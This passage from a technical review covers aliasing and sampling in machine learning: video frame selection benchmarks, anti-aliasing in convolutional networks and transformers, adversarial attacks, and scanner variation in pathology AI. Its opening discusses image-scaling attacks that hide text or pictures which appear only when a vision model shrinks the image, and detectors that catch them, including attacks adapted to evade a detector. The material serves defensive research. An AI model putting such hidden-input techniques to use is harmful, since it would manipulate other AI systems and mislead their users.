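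Resizing to a random size makes it harder to prepare an image in advance, but it can leave the visible picture noisy. Lohn's hidden pictures were designed for a model that takes 299 × 299 pixels, and a second model that takes 224 × 224 almost never recognised them. Their stray pixels still reduced the second model's accuracy on the visible pictures from 71.3% to 34.3%.

Random sizes also disrupt most identical pairs, since each pattern cancels only for a particular method and ratio, but other pairs may still exist. At a ratio of 3.01, Cakiroglu and colleagues ruled out their patterns for bicubic scaling but found one for bilinear scaling that changes pixels by one level.

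Software can also compare several versions of an image and reject it if their contents differ. ScaleGuard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built, checks for text that is absent at full size but appears consistently in smaller copies. It reduced the success rate of hidden text from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the researchers adapted their images to evade it.

ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 ordinary images in the first test, but with so few images, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. It also has to run a model on ten versions of every image. When the researchers counted only exact matches with the hidden text as successes, the first pair of success rates became 15.7% and 5.7%.

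*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection of images that hide a whole picture, even when the attacker knows about the detector.

Trail of Bits would prefer systems to limit the size of uploads rather than shrink images. Users with a photograph over the limit would then have to crop or shrink it themselves, but they could check the result before sending it.

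## Picking frames from video

A camera may record 30 frames a second, but an AI model that answers questions about video usually receives only a small fraction of them. Google's Gemini models take one frame a second by default, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). Others take a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, however long the video is. LLaVA-OV, an open model used in *EchoPrune* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), normally takes 32. According to *EARS* (2026), even spacing is popular because it's simple, but it assumes the information is spread evenly over time.

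Systems drop frames mainly to reduce computation. LLaVA-OV turns each frame into 196 tokens, the units of data that a language model processes, so 32 frames take about 6,300 tokens. All the frames of a one-minute video would take more than 350,000.

Keeping one frame in 30 is nearest-neighbour scaling applied to time. It doesn't filter out fast changes first, so they can vanish or alias into slower ones. Averaging each group of 30 frames would act as a filter, but it would smear anything that moved and leave only a faint trace of a brief event.

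### What falls between frames

If frames are T seconds apart and an event lasts d seconds, the chance that at least one frame shows it is d/T, up to a maximum of 1. At one frame a second, a 0.2-second event has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a frame. If a model takes 32 frames from an hour of video, the frames are almost two minutes apart and the chance for the same event is about 1 in 560.

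When none of the chosen frames shows the event, the model receives the same data as it would if the event had never happened. The same loss of information occurred with the pairs of images that became identical when software shrank them.

Counting events is even harder. If three 0.2-second events happen at unrelated moments, sampling one frame a second catches all three less than 1% of the time and misses all three about half the time. If the events repeat exactly once a second, the frames show either all of them or none, like the LED lamp that looked permanently on or off.

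Sparse frames can also make events appear in reverse order. Suppose four lamps light up in the order A, B, C, D, over and over, and each stays lit for a third of a second. At one frame per second, the sequence moves on three steps between frames, so the frames show A, D, C, B and the lamps appear to run backwards.

Five frames a second would catch every 0.2-second event at least once. But one frame of a ball beside a wall doesn't show whether the ball is arriving or leaving. Catching each event at least twice requires ten frames a second.

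Simpler software has the same limit. *Data collection from highways* (2026) describes a system that counts vehicles as they cross a band in the picture. At 5 frames a second its error stayed near 40% at every image resolution, because vehicles jumped over the band between frames. To avoid this, the frame rate must be at least

V · s / w,

where V is the highest speed in metres per second, s is the number of pixels per metre and w is the thickness of the band in pixels. For a car at 30 metres per second, with 10 pixels per metre and a 40-pixel band, the minimum is 7.5 frames a second. The study warns that people often blame the detector for the missing vehicles.

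### Moment-Video

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 videos, with one question about each video. Nearly half the questions ask for a count, such as how many shots a player fires in a game. The others ask whether something happened, what it looked like or what resulted from it. Annotators rejected questions that a viewer could answer without seeing the key moment. In a sample of 300 videos, they timed 609 events that the answers depended on. The median event lasted 0.54 seconds, and 88% lasted a second or less.

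People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. The best model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6% with ByteDance's own video processing, which uses an undisclosed number of frames. When the researchers instead supplied one frame a second, up to 64 frames, its score fell to 24.0%.

They also gave four models more frames per second:

| Model | 1 per second | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
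| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |

Both Gemini models improved by about ten percentage points and then levelled off. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop above 5 frames a second is about 20 questions in 1,000, so it could be due to chance.

The two Qwen models did not always receive frames at the stated rate, because their input was capped at 64 frames at the lowest rate and 128 at the others. At 16 frames a second, 128 frames cover 8 seconds, about the median length of the videos, so the software had to drop frames from roughly half of them. Liu and colleagues therefore compared some models on short videos that stayed within the limit at both 1 and 8 frames a second. GPT-5.4 rose from 17.1% to 31.8% and Qwen3.6-27B from 24.5% to 32.0%,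 but InternVL3.5-30B-A3B fell from 21.5% to 19.0%.

### Enough evidence, wrong answer

For 300 of the questions, two annotators checked whether the frames each model had received showed every necessary event clearly enough to answer the question. For each model, the table gives the number of questions with sufficient evidence and the model's accuracy on those questions alone.

| Model | Sufficient at 1 per second | Accuracy on these | Sufficient at 8 per second | Accuracy on these |
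|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 38.5% | 253 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69 | 34.8% | 291 | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69 | 31.9% | 291 | 31.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69 | 29.0% | 278 | 25.5% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 69 | 30.4% | 278 | 21.2% |

At 8 frames a second, the four open models received enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, but they answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those correctly. GPT-5.4 received enough evidence for fewer questions because it accepted at most 50 frames.

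At one frame a second, Qwen3.6-27B got 226 of the 300 questions wrong, and the frames contained enough evidence to answer only 47 of those. At 8 frames a second it got 208 wrong, and the frames contained enough evidence to answer 199 of those. The extra frames supplied the missing evidence for 222 questions but produced only 18 more correct answers.

The review probably overstates how much usable evidence reached the models. The annotators had the correct answer in front of them, which makes a faint clue easier to recognise. A frame could also show an event clearly but lose the detail when the model's software shrank it.

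The models did make some use of the evidence. When Liu and colleagues deleted the frames showing the key events, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the 300 questions fell from 30.7% to 15.7%. Shuffling the frames cut its counting accuracy from 21.4% to 11.0%, so it was also using their order. But the models were poor at locating events. When the researchers asked three of them for start and end times, none found all the necessary events in more than 10% of the questions, although about 97% of the events had at least one frame inside them.

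### Shapes that appear only in motion

For *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) made videos in which each frame, seen alone, looks like random black and white dots. In most of the videos, the dots inside a hidden word or object move one way and the dots around it move the other way, so people see the shape as soon as the video plays. Six people identified about 98% of the 451 videos correctly, while every model scored 0%.

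Three people and four models then tried again at different frame rates. The people scored 0% at 1 frame per second, 12.8% at 5, 59.4% at 10 and 95.0% at 20. The models scored 0% at every rate up to 30, so a lack of frames can't be the whole explanation.

Video sampled at one frame a second may still contain the information needed to find the shape, even though people scored 0% at that rate. The dots form the same pattern a second later, shifted in opposite directions inside and outside the shape. A program designed to look for those shifts should be able to find the shape.

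Two models trained on 400 of the videos still scored 0% on the rest. But when the researchers used an older computer-vision method to calculate where the motion changed direction, and drew those boundaries on the frames, GPT-4o's score rose to 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B's to 51.5%. The frames therefore contained enough information to reveal many of the shapes, and the models could recognise them once another program had compared the frames.

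Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' design prevents them from extracting patterns over time. Resizing may also have contributed, because the dots are only one to three pixels wide and shrinking could blur them together. The boundary test doesn't rule this out, since an outline survives shrinking better than separate dots do.

The frame-rate test used only GPT-4o and three small Qwen models. The main test also included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, but no models from 2026, so current models may no longer score zero.

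### Counting events

More recent models still have trouble counting. Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, generated 24-second videos of a ball hitting walls, an object blinking and a display changing state. Each video contained up to 12 events, at rates from one every two seconds to four a second. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received about one frame a second, gave the correct count for 19.6% of the ball videos, 6.4% of the blinking videos and 37.1% of the state-change videos.

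Frame selection explains much of the difference. A new state stays on the display until the next change, so at one change a second or slower, every state appears in at least one frame. At those rates, Gemini reliably counted up to 12 changes, meaning it was right at least 80% of the time. At 1.5 changes a second, some states fall between frames, and Gemini was reliable only up to two changes. After a blink, the display looks the same as before, so later frames don't show that it happened, and Gemini couldn't reliably count even one.

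The researchers then gave Gemini more frames of the ball. Four frames a second raised its accuracy to 29.3%. Three frames centred on each wall contact raised it to 68.6%, but this task was easier because there was one group of frames for each contact. Even with every contact shown, Gemini was right only 57% of the time with eight contacts and almost never with ten or more.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on blinking point more towards missing frames. It scored 7.1% at one frame a second, 14.4% at two and 76.4% with frames centred on each blink. Baskar and colleagues couldn't test it at higher fixed frame rates because the service accepted at most 50 images per request.

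Centred frames made both models much worse at counting state changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 55% at two frames a second and 8.5% with centred frames. The researchers suggest that a model needs the frames between changes to keep track of the state. That can't be true of every model, because Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 26.6% to 69.4% with centred frames.

### Matching sound to picture

*AVTRACE* (Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open models could judge if sound and picture were in sync, which depends on frames as well as audio. The models scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, below the 55.6% they would have scored by always answering "out of sync". Two of the models received only the first 30 seconds of each clip, so they missed some of the evidence. The median clip for this task lasted 50 seconds.

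Zhang and colleagues also varied the frame rate for one of those two models, Gemma4-E4B, from one frame every eight seconds to two frames a second. The share of events whose start the model timed to within a second rose from 8.4% to 26.4%, but its accuracy on synchronisation barely changed, from 43.8% to 44.2%. Extra training on timing tasks raised Gemma's synchronisation score on the main test from 46.9% to 57.6%, only just above the score for always giving the same answer.

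### Choosing frames to suit the question

Adaptive frame selection takes a limited number of frames from the parts of a video most likely to matter. A typical method scores candidate frames by how well they match the question, then keeps some of them. Keeping only the highest-scoring frames can produce a set of near-identical frames from one scene. *RIDGE* (2026) describes several ways to avoid this. Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS) balances relevance against coverage of the whole video, and BOLT picks frames at random, with higher-scoring frames more likely to be chosen.

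The gains are modest. In *Towards Fast and Effective Long Video Understanding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a method called AdaQ improved two models' results on a long-video test by 3.1% and 4.0% compared with using evenly spaced frames. Simply taking the highest-scoring frames worked well for questions about a single detail, but it lowered one model's result by 6.2% on questions about a whole video.

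On Moment-Video, AKS and another selector gave no consistent improvement over 64 evenly spaced frames. Gemma-4-31B gained about one percentage point, while the other two models lost up to 0.9. Both selectors caught slightly fewer of the 609 timed events than even spacing, because frames that match a question's wording don't necessarily show the moment that answers it.

A selector also can't choose a frame it never examined. In a 52-minute video described in *FORTE* (2026), a man briefly raises his right hand. Evenly spaced candidate frames at 102 and 104 seconds both missed the gesture. FORTE examines extra frames in promising places, and it found the gesture at 102.37 seconds.

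Another approach keeps more frames but less of each one. EchoPrune discards parts of a frame that can be predicted from the previous frame, and favours parts that relate to the question. This let the LLaVA-OV model use 256 frames with the number of tokens it would normally need for 32, and its average score on several video tests rose from 52.1 to 54.7. In an hour-long video, though, 256 frames are still about 14 seconds apart.

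In September 2026, Google gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and two other models the ability to choose which parts of a video to watch and at what speed, tbreak reports. The models can also use the audio or transcript to decide where to look. Agentpedia (2026), a guide that follows Google's announcement, reports up to 88% fewer tokens, 66% lower cost and 7% better accuracy. These best-case figures suggest that the feature reduces cost more than it improves accuracy. It could help with brief events if a sound or a visible change prompts the model to look more closely, but a silent 0.2-second event that leaves no trace would not prompt it to do so.

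## Downsampling inside neural networks

After software selects and resizes a frame, the neural network samples it again. ResNet-50, for example, reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid in five steps, each halving the width and height. Most image classifiers have no anti-aliasing filter before these steps, so a pattern can alias inside the network even if the input image had no aliasing.

### How a network skips positions

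Many image networks are built from convolutions. A small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the kernel by its weights and adds up the results. The sum might show how strongly that spot resembles a vertical edge. The sums from all positions form a new image, called a feature map, which the next layer processes in the same way. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of kernels, and each produces its own map, or channel.

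The stride is how far the kernel moves between calculations. With a stride of 2, the network calculates a sum at every second position in each direction. The output is the same as if it had calculated every sum and thrown away three quarters of them. Pooling also shrinks a feature map. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and average pooling keeps the mean.

Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, cut the image into patches of perhaps 16 × 16 pixels and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this step is a convolution with a stride of 16.

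Suppose one row of a feature map is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A layer that keeps every second value, starting with the first, outputs 0, 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one place, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same layer outputs 1, 1, 1, 1. The fine stripes have aliased to solid black or solid white, depending on their position.

A simple filter would replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Both versions of the row would then become 0.5 throughout. The stripes would still be lost, but the result would be their true average and wouldn't depend on their position.

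A layer with a stride of 2 is guaranteed to treat a pattern consistently only if the pattern moves by an even number of places. Each further halving of the resolution doubles the smallest such shift, so after five halvings the guarantee holds only for shifts that are multiples of 32 pixels.

### Blurring before pooling

Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that moving an image by a single pixel could drastically change a network's output. Engineers had often assumed that convolution made a network insensitive to an object's position.

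The standard remedy comes from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019). Earlier designers treated blurring and max pooling as alternatives and preferred max pooling because it gave better accuracy. Zhang split max pooling into two steps, finding the maximum at every position and then dropping most of the results, and put a blur between them.

For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After the row is shifted by one place, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the results are much closer: 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it.

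Zhang tested the change on ImageNet photographs. In the table, consistency is how often a network gives the same answer for two different shifts of the same photograph.

| Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with blur | Consistency, standard | Consistency, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.6% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
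| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

For comparison, doubling the number of layers in ResNet-50 raised consistency by only 0.6 points. The gain in accuracy was surprising because blurring removes information. Zhang suggests that blurring acts as regularisation, making the network less likely to rely on incidental detail.

ResNet-50's answer still changed almost 9% of the time. One possible reason is that Zhang saved computation by not filtering the network's first strided layer, which handles the finest detail.

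Training alone doesn't solve the problem. It rewards correct answers but doesn't directly reward giving the same answer when an image shifts. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, a VGG network trained on shifted images was 96.6% consistent, and adding the blur raised this to 98.4%. When Zhang let training adjust the blur's weights, consistency fell to 97.3%.

The blur also helped less with images unlike the training data. In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested anti-aliased networks and found that shifting such an image by one pixel still had up to a 20% chance of changing the top answer.

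### Aliasing without shrinking

Azulay and Weiss attribute the remaining sensitivity to the network's non-linear steps. After each convolution, a network applies an activation function, often one that sets every negative value to zero. This creates new frequencies, as the squared term did in microphones. For example, squaring a wave of 0.4 cycles per place produces one of 0.8. The feature map can only represent frequencies up to 0.5, so the new wave appears at 0.2. A blur later in the network can't separate it from a real wave at that frequency.

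*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) addresses aliasing from activation functions as well as from downsampling. The usual method for activation functions is to interpolate the feature map onto a grid twice as fine, apply the function there, filter out the high frequencies and return to the original grid.

Transformers also need a different attention step, because the usual one, which lets each patch use information from the others, doesn't respond consistently when the image moves by part of a patch. Michaeli and Soudry used a variant that compares whole channels. It multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products, so the sum stays the same if both channels move together. They also replaced the single jump of 16 pixels with several smaller reductions, because one filter strong enough for the whole jump would have erased most of the detail.

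The table compares their design with the standard XCiT-Small, the transformer they started from, and with adaptive sampling, an alternative remedy. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly at every position tested on a half-pixel grid.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Accuracy at the worst shift |
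|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) introduced adaptive sampling, in which the network compares each possible set of samples and keeps the strongest. In the row 0, 1, 0, 1, it would keep the ones wherever the row started. The network's answer then stays the same when the image shifts by whole pixels, but the stripes still become solid white. Because this aliasing remains, Chaman and Dokmanić also recommend a filter.

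### When aliased channels keep the information

A single channel can alias badly even when the layer as a whole loses no information. Suppose a layer with a stride of 2 has two kernels, one that copies the value at each sampled position and one that copies the next value. For the row 0, 1, 0, 1, the first channel contains only zeros and the second only ones. Neither channel shows the alternating pattern, but together they contain every original value.

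Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, state the general condition using frame theory, the mathematics of representing a signal with more numbers than it strictly needs. For a layer with stride d and an input of length L, they define

Gₙ(k) = (1/d) · Σ ŵⱼ(k) · ŵⱼ(k − nL/d)*,

where the sum runs over the kernels, ŵⱼ(k) is the response of kernel j to frequency k, and the star marks a complex conjugate. Frequencies that are L/d apart become indistinguishable in a single channel, and Gₙ measures how strongly the kernels, taken together, mix them up. The layer preserves the energy of every input, up to a fixed factor, exactly when G₀ is the same at all frequencies and every other Gₙ is zero. In the two-kernel example, the contributions to G₁ are equal and opposite, so they cancel.

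Cancellation becomes easier with more channels. Haider and colleagues show that for suitably scaled random kernels, the unwanted terms have a mean of zero and a variance between 1/M and 2/M, where M is the number of channels. They also propose a penalty that pushes kernels towards cancellation during training. In one setting, it took about 1/32 as long to calculate as an existing method. The analysis covers only the linear part of a layer, with one-dimensional kernels, and they didn't test whether the penalty improves accuracy on a real task.

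An earlier experiment suggests that trained networks do use several channels in this way. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) trained networks to tell apart 400 combinations of horizontal and vertical wave frequencies. A 20-layer network identified 99.2% correctly, although more than half of the frequency components in its shrunken feature maps were aliased. When the pictures were noisy, adding channels helped but adding layers didn't.

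### Grids in X-ray explanations

Aliasing can also spoil an explanation of a network's answer. B-cos networks are designed so that software can calculate how much each pixel contributed to a diagnosis. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found that maps of these contributions contained a regular grid. Strided layers give some pixels more influence than their neighbours, so the grid accurately reflects the network's calculation, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the patient's chest.

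The researchers replaced the strided steps with either Zhang's blur or a filter that uses a Fourier transform to remove high frequencies. Both removed the grid. In a pneumonia test with ResNet-50, the overlap between the highlighted area and the regions marked on the X-rays rose from 4.7% to 10.6% with the blur and 9.6% with the Fourier filter. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.2% with the blur and 79.9% with the Fourier filter.

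However, the share of the supporting evidence that fell inside the marked regions dropped from 24.1% to 20.1% and 21.1%. A grid breaks a highlighted area into scattered dots, which lowers the overlap even when the dots are in the right place, so the overlap may have improved partly because the map had less of this grid pattern. The filters also reduced performance more on a harder test with 14 kinds of abnormality, where ResNet-50's average precision fell from 53.5% to about 48%.

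### Noise and pooling

Random noise contains all frequencies, so it aliases whenever a network drops samples without filtering first. Averaging k independent readings divides the variance of the noise by k, while keeping only one leaves it unchanged. Max pooling has an added problem because it tends to select whichever reading the noise has pushed up.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) trained ResNet-50 with different kinds of pooling near its input and tested it on noisy pictures. On aircraft models, it scored 43.1% with average pooling, 27.3% with max pooling and 24.7% when it kept one value from each window. On birds, the scores were 26.8%, 26.1% and 25.6%, so the benefit of average pooling depends heavily on the task.

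They also compared 1,174 existing models and concluded that transformers with larger patches resist noise better. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured how far each model's rank changed when they added noise. One transformer with 32-pixel patches climbed 506 places and its 16-pixel counterpart climbed 375, but their accuracy fell by nearly the same amount, 16.5 and 16.9 percentage points respectively. The 32-pixel model was still less accurate than the 16-pixel one on noisy pictures.

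### Do adversarial attacks exploit aliasing?

Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes, often too faint to see, that make a model give a different answer. An attacker could create them by concentrating the changes on the values that strided layers keep when downsampling, as with the pictures hidden in large images.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this idea by adding filters to the networks' pooling, strided and activation layers, and adjusting the activation function so that at least 60% of the values in each channel would pass through. They then attacked the networks with full knowledge of how each one worked. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack. Attack strength is the most any colour value could change, on a scale of 0 to 255.

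| Version | No attack | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Blur on the input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Trained on attacked images | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |

Anti-aliasing helped a great deal against the weakest attack and very little against the strongest, so attacks must have other ways to succeed.

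Ribeiro and Schön had been more sceptical a year earlier, after studying an unmodified network. They ran ImageNet pictures through ResNet-34 and compared the feature maps immediately before and after each reduction in size. About half of the frequency components were aliased. The share was almost the same for pictures the network labelled correctly and those it labelled incorrectly, and it rose only slightly under attack. They concluded that aliasing didn't appear to be the main weakness that attacks exploit.

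The two findings are compatible. Ribeiro and Schön counted aliased components, but an attack could change the contents of components that were already aliased without raising the count. Their result is good evidence that attacks don't work by creating much more aliasing, but it can't show how the network would behave without aliasing.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did intervene, which is a better way to test for a cause, but they changed several things at once. Their filters remove fine detail as well as aliases, and ignoring fine detail may by itself make a network harder to attack. Blurring only the input helped much less, which suggests that lost detail isn't the whole explanation. On ResNet-50, however, the filters without the adjusted activation function did significantly worse than the full set of changes. They also didn't measure how much aliasing remained in each version. A cleaner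 test would compare a blur before each downsampling step with a similar blur after it, since both smooth the features but only the first prevents aliases.

For now, aliasing seems to contribute to weak attacks but not to be the main cause of adversarial examples. Anti-aliasing may still be useful alongside training on attacked images. Anti-aliasing the first two of the network's five blocks raised accuracy from 22.3% to 38.3% under a strong attack that limited the total change to the picture, but lowered it from 42.1% to 39.5% under the strongest attack in the table.

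### Slower networks and moving cameras

Zhang's blur adds at most 12.3% to the running time of a small VGG network. Removing nearly all aliasing slows a network far more. In *UNet-AF*, Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026) redesigned a network that sharpens blurred pictures, so that moving the input would move the output by the same amount. The redesign cut the mismatch between the two movements by a factor of more than 100, but it also cut the network's speed from 2,114 pictures a second to 290. A faster version processed 552 a second but lost most of the improvement.

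Fixing only some of the layers brought almost no benefit. Putting back a single ordinary activation function, upsampling step or pooling layer lost most of the gain. On this strict measure, Zhang's pooling and average pooling were hardly better than plain max pooling, even though average pooling resists noise. The sharpened pictures were slightly better than the original network's, but this came from changes to normalisation and edge handling. Adding the anti-aliasing filters afterwards lowered quality a little.

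Most of these tests use wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. But a camera that turns slightly loses a column of pixels on one side and gains a new one on the other. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that realistic shifts of a few pixels still drastically changed the output of DINOv2. It also tested the alias-free convolutional design from 2023 by using the network to find the most similar picture in a collection. A one-pixel wrap-around shift didn't change the result, but a realistic one made the network return a very different picture.

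Scanvic and colleagues are more optimistic and cite the 2023 work as evidence that stability under wrap-around shifts carries over to realistic ones. Both views can be right if the design helps on average but fails on some pictures. Filtering can't guarantee the same answer after a camera moves, because the new picture has different pixels at its edges.

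## The same object digitised by different devices

Two devices rarely produce the same numbers from the same object, so a model trained on images from one may give different answers on images from the other. This is hard to measure with ordinary photographs because the light and viewpoint change between shots. It is easier to measure in pathology, where pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides, and a scanner photographs each slide through a microscope lens. A laboratory can scan the same slide on several devices, so the differences between the images come from digitisation, not the tissue. These differences count as sensory dissonance because an ideal sensor would record the slide the same way every time.

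### What differs between scanners

According to *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025), a scanner's optics affect sharpness, its light source affects contrast and can add artefacts, and each manufacturer's software processes and compresses the image differently. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* points out that researchers often then cut pieces out of the manufacturers' files and save them as JPEGs, which adds more compression errors.

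*Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* compares scanners at three hospitals. One produced warm colours and tended to saturate where the stain was strongest, another produced colder colours, and the third recorded more background noise. Each hospital scanned its own slides, so differences in staining may explain some of the variation. According to the study, such differences generally don't trouble pathologists.

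Differences between scanners are easy to miss without paired scans. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five machines and cut out 480 matching regions. When they plotted the colours of all the images together, the results from different scanners overlapped, because tissue itself varies so much. When they instead compared each region with the same region on a reference scanner, three of the other four scanners separated clearly. The fourth, which did not, came from the same manufacturer as the reference.

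### From dividing cells to foundation models

In an early study, *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained a detector to find dividing cells in breast cancer. Its scores could range from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it found every dividing cell and reported no false ones. The average score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.359 when they came from different ones.

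Some changes of scanner lowered detection scores far more than others. On images from one scanner, a detector trained on images from a second scored 0.574, while one trained on images from a third scored only 0.138, even though the same company made the second and third scanners. Each scanner's slides came from different patients, and there were only ten test cases per scanner, so differences in tissue may explain part of the gap.

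SCORPION removes that uncertainty. Ryu and colleagues trained a network to mark cancer, the supporting tissue around it and the background, using slides from two of the five scanners. They compared its maps of the same region for every pair of scanners. On a scale where 100 means identical, the average overlap was 84.9, and the worst pair scored 75.6. Small errors in lining up the scans would lower these figures even for a perfect network.

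Many newer systems rely on a foundation model, a large network that has learned from many slides to turn part of a tissue image into a list of numbers. A smaller model then uses those numbers for a particular task. Carloni and colleagues tested five foundation models on 323 lung cancer specimens. They scanned each specimen seven times, using six scanners, one of them at two magnifications. The task was to predict from the tissue's appearance whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug.

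For each of the 224 test specimens, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's scores across scanners by the average score. The typical ratio ranged from 0.32 to 0.45, depending on the foundation model. Changing only the magnification produced much less variation, between 0.12 and 0.17, so the make of scanner mattered more. The ratio becomes very large when the average score is close to zero, so it is better for comparing models than for estimating how many patients would get a different answer.

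### Stable rankings, shifting probabilities

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five machines and used 14 models to predict tumour grade and three routine markers that guide treatment. The models' AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than one without it, stayed largely the same across scanners.

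But the predicted probabilities shifted from scanner to scanner. Suppose one scanner adds 0.1 to every patient's probability. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a patient who would have scored 0.45 now scores 0.55 and crosses a threshold of 0.5. AUC alone can't reveal this shift. For example, *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 for a lung cancer model on three scanners. These figures show that the rankings were about equally good, but not that one threshold would suit all three scanners.

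None of the 14 models was reliably robust, and neither size nor recency predicted which would do better. Models trained on both images and text seemed the most stable, though they weren't among the most accurate.

### Why prostate grades barely changed

A prostate cancer study, *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, December 2025), had more encouraging results. The researchers scanned 339 slides from patients in the Kurdistan region of Iraq on three machines, including a low-cost compact one, and tested three AI models, two of which used foundation models. The models gave most slides the same grade on every scanner, and most of the other grades differed by one step.

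Average agreement between scanners, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from 0.872 to 0.956 depending on the model and grading scale. Agreement was lower, at about 0.80, between pathologists who graded a sample of the slides.

However, the measure weights disagreements by the square of their size, so small ones count for relatively little: a one-step difference counts a quarter as much as a two-step one. Also, almost half the slides were benign, and agreement on the cancerous slides alone is probably lower.

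The task probably explains part of the contrast with the EGFR results. Prostate grades depend on the shape and arrangement of glands, which remain recognisable when colour or sharpness changes. Outlining tumours also depends on large structures, and in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, the average overlap with the correct outline varied only from 82.9% to 84.6% across five scanners. A mutation has no such obvious shape, so a model must rely on subtler clues. The prostate models also received images with pixels one micrometre wide, about four times as wide as in the original scans, and shrinking the images that much would hide many differences in fine detail.

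But results can differ even for the same task. Park, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, also predicted EGFR mutations in 323 specimens, using the same six scanner models as Carloni and colleagues. They combined several prediction models trained on 11,894 slides from at least five kinds of scanner. For 90.4% of specimens, the yes-or-no predictions from five of the six scanners agreed. More varied training data probably helped, but comparing yes-or-no predictions also misses any change in score that doesn't cross the threshold.

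The effect of changing scanners also depends on the foundation model. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested models on 14 diagnoses of sarcomas and tumours that resemble them. Accuracy dropped noticeably for CONCH-v1.5 and Virchow when the training slides came from a different scanner, while TITAN and UNI-v2 remained accurate. CONCH-v1.5 was one of the image-and-text models that had seemed most stable on breast cancer, so a model's robustness on one task may not carry over to another.

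### Changing the sensor in an ordinary camera

Image processing can remove much of the difference between devices. In *ISP4ML*, Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019) trained a small image classifier on pictures from one simulated camera sensor and tested it on pictures from another. The change of sensor reduced accuracy by 21.8 percentage points with raw sensor data and by 4.3 points with standard image processing.

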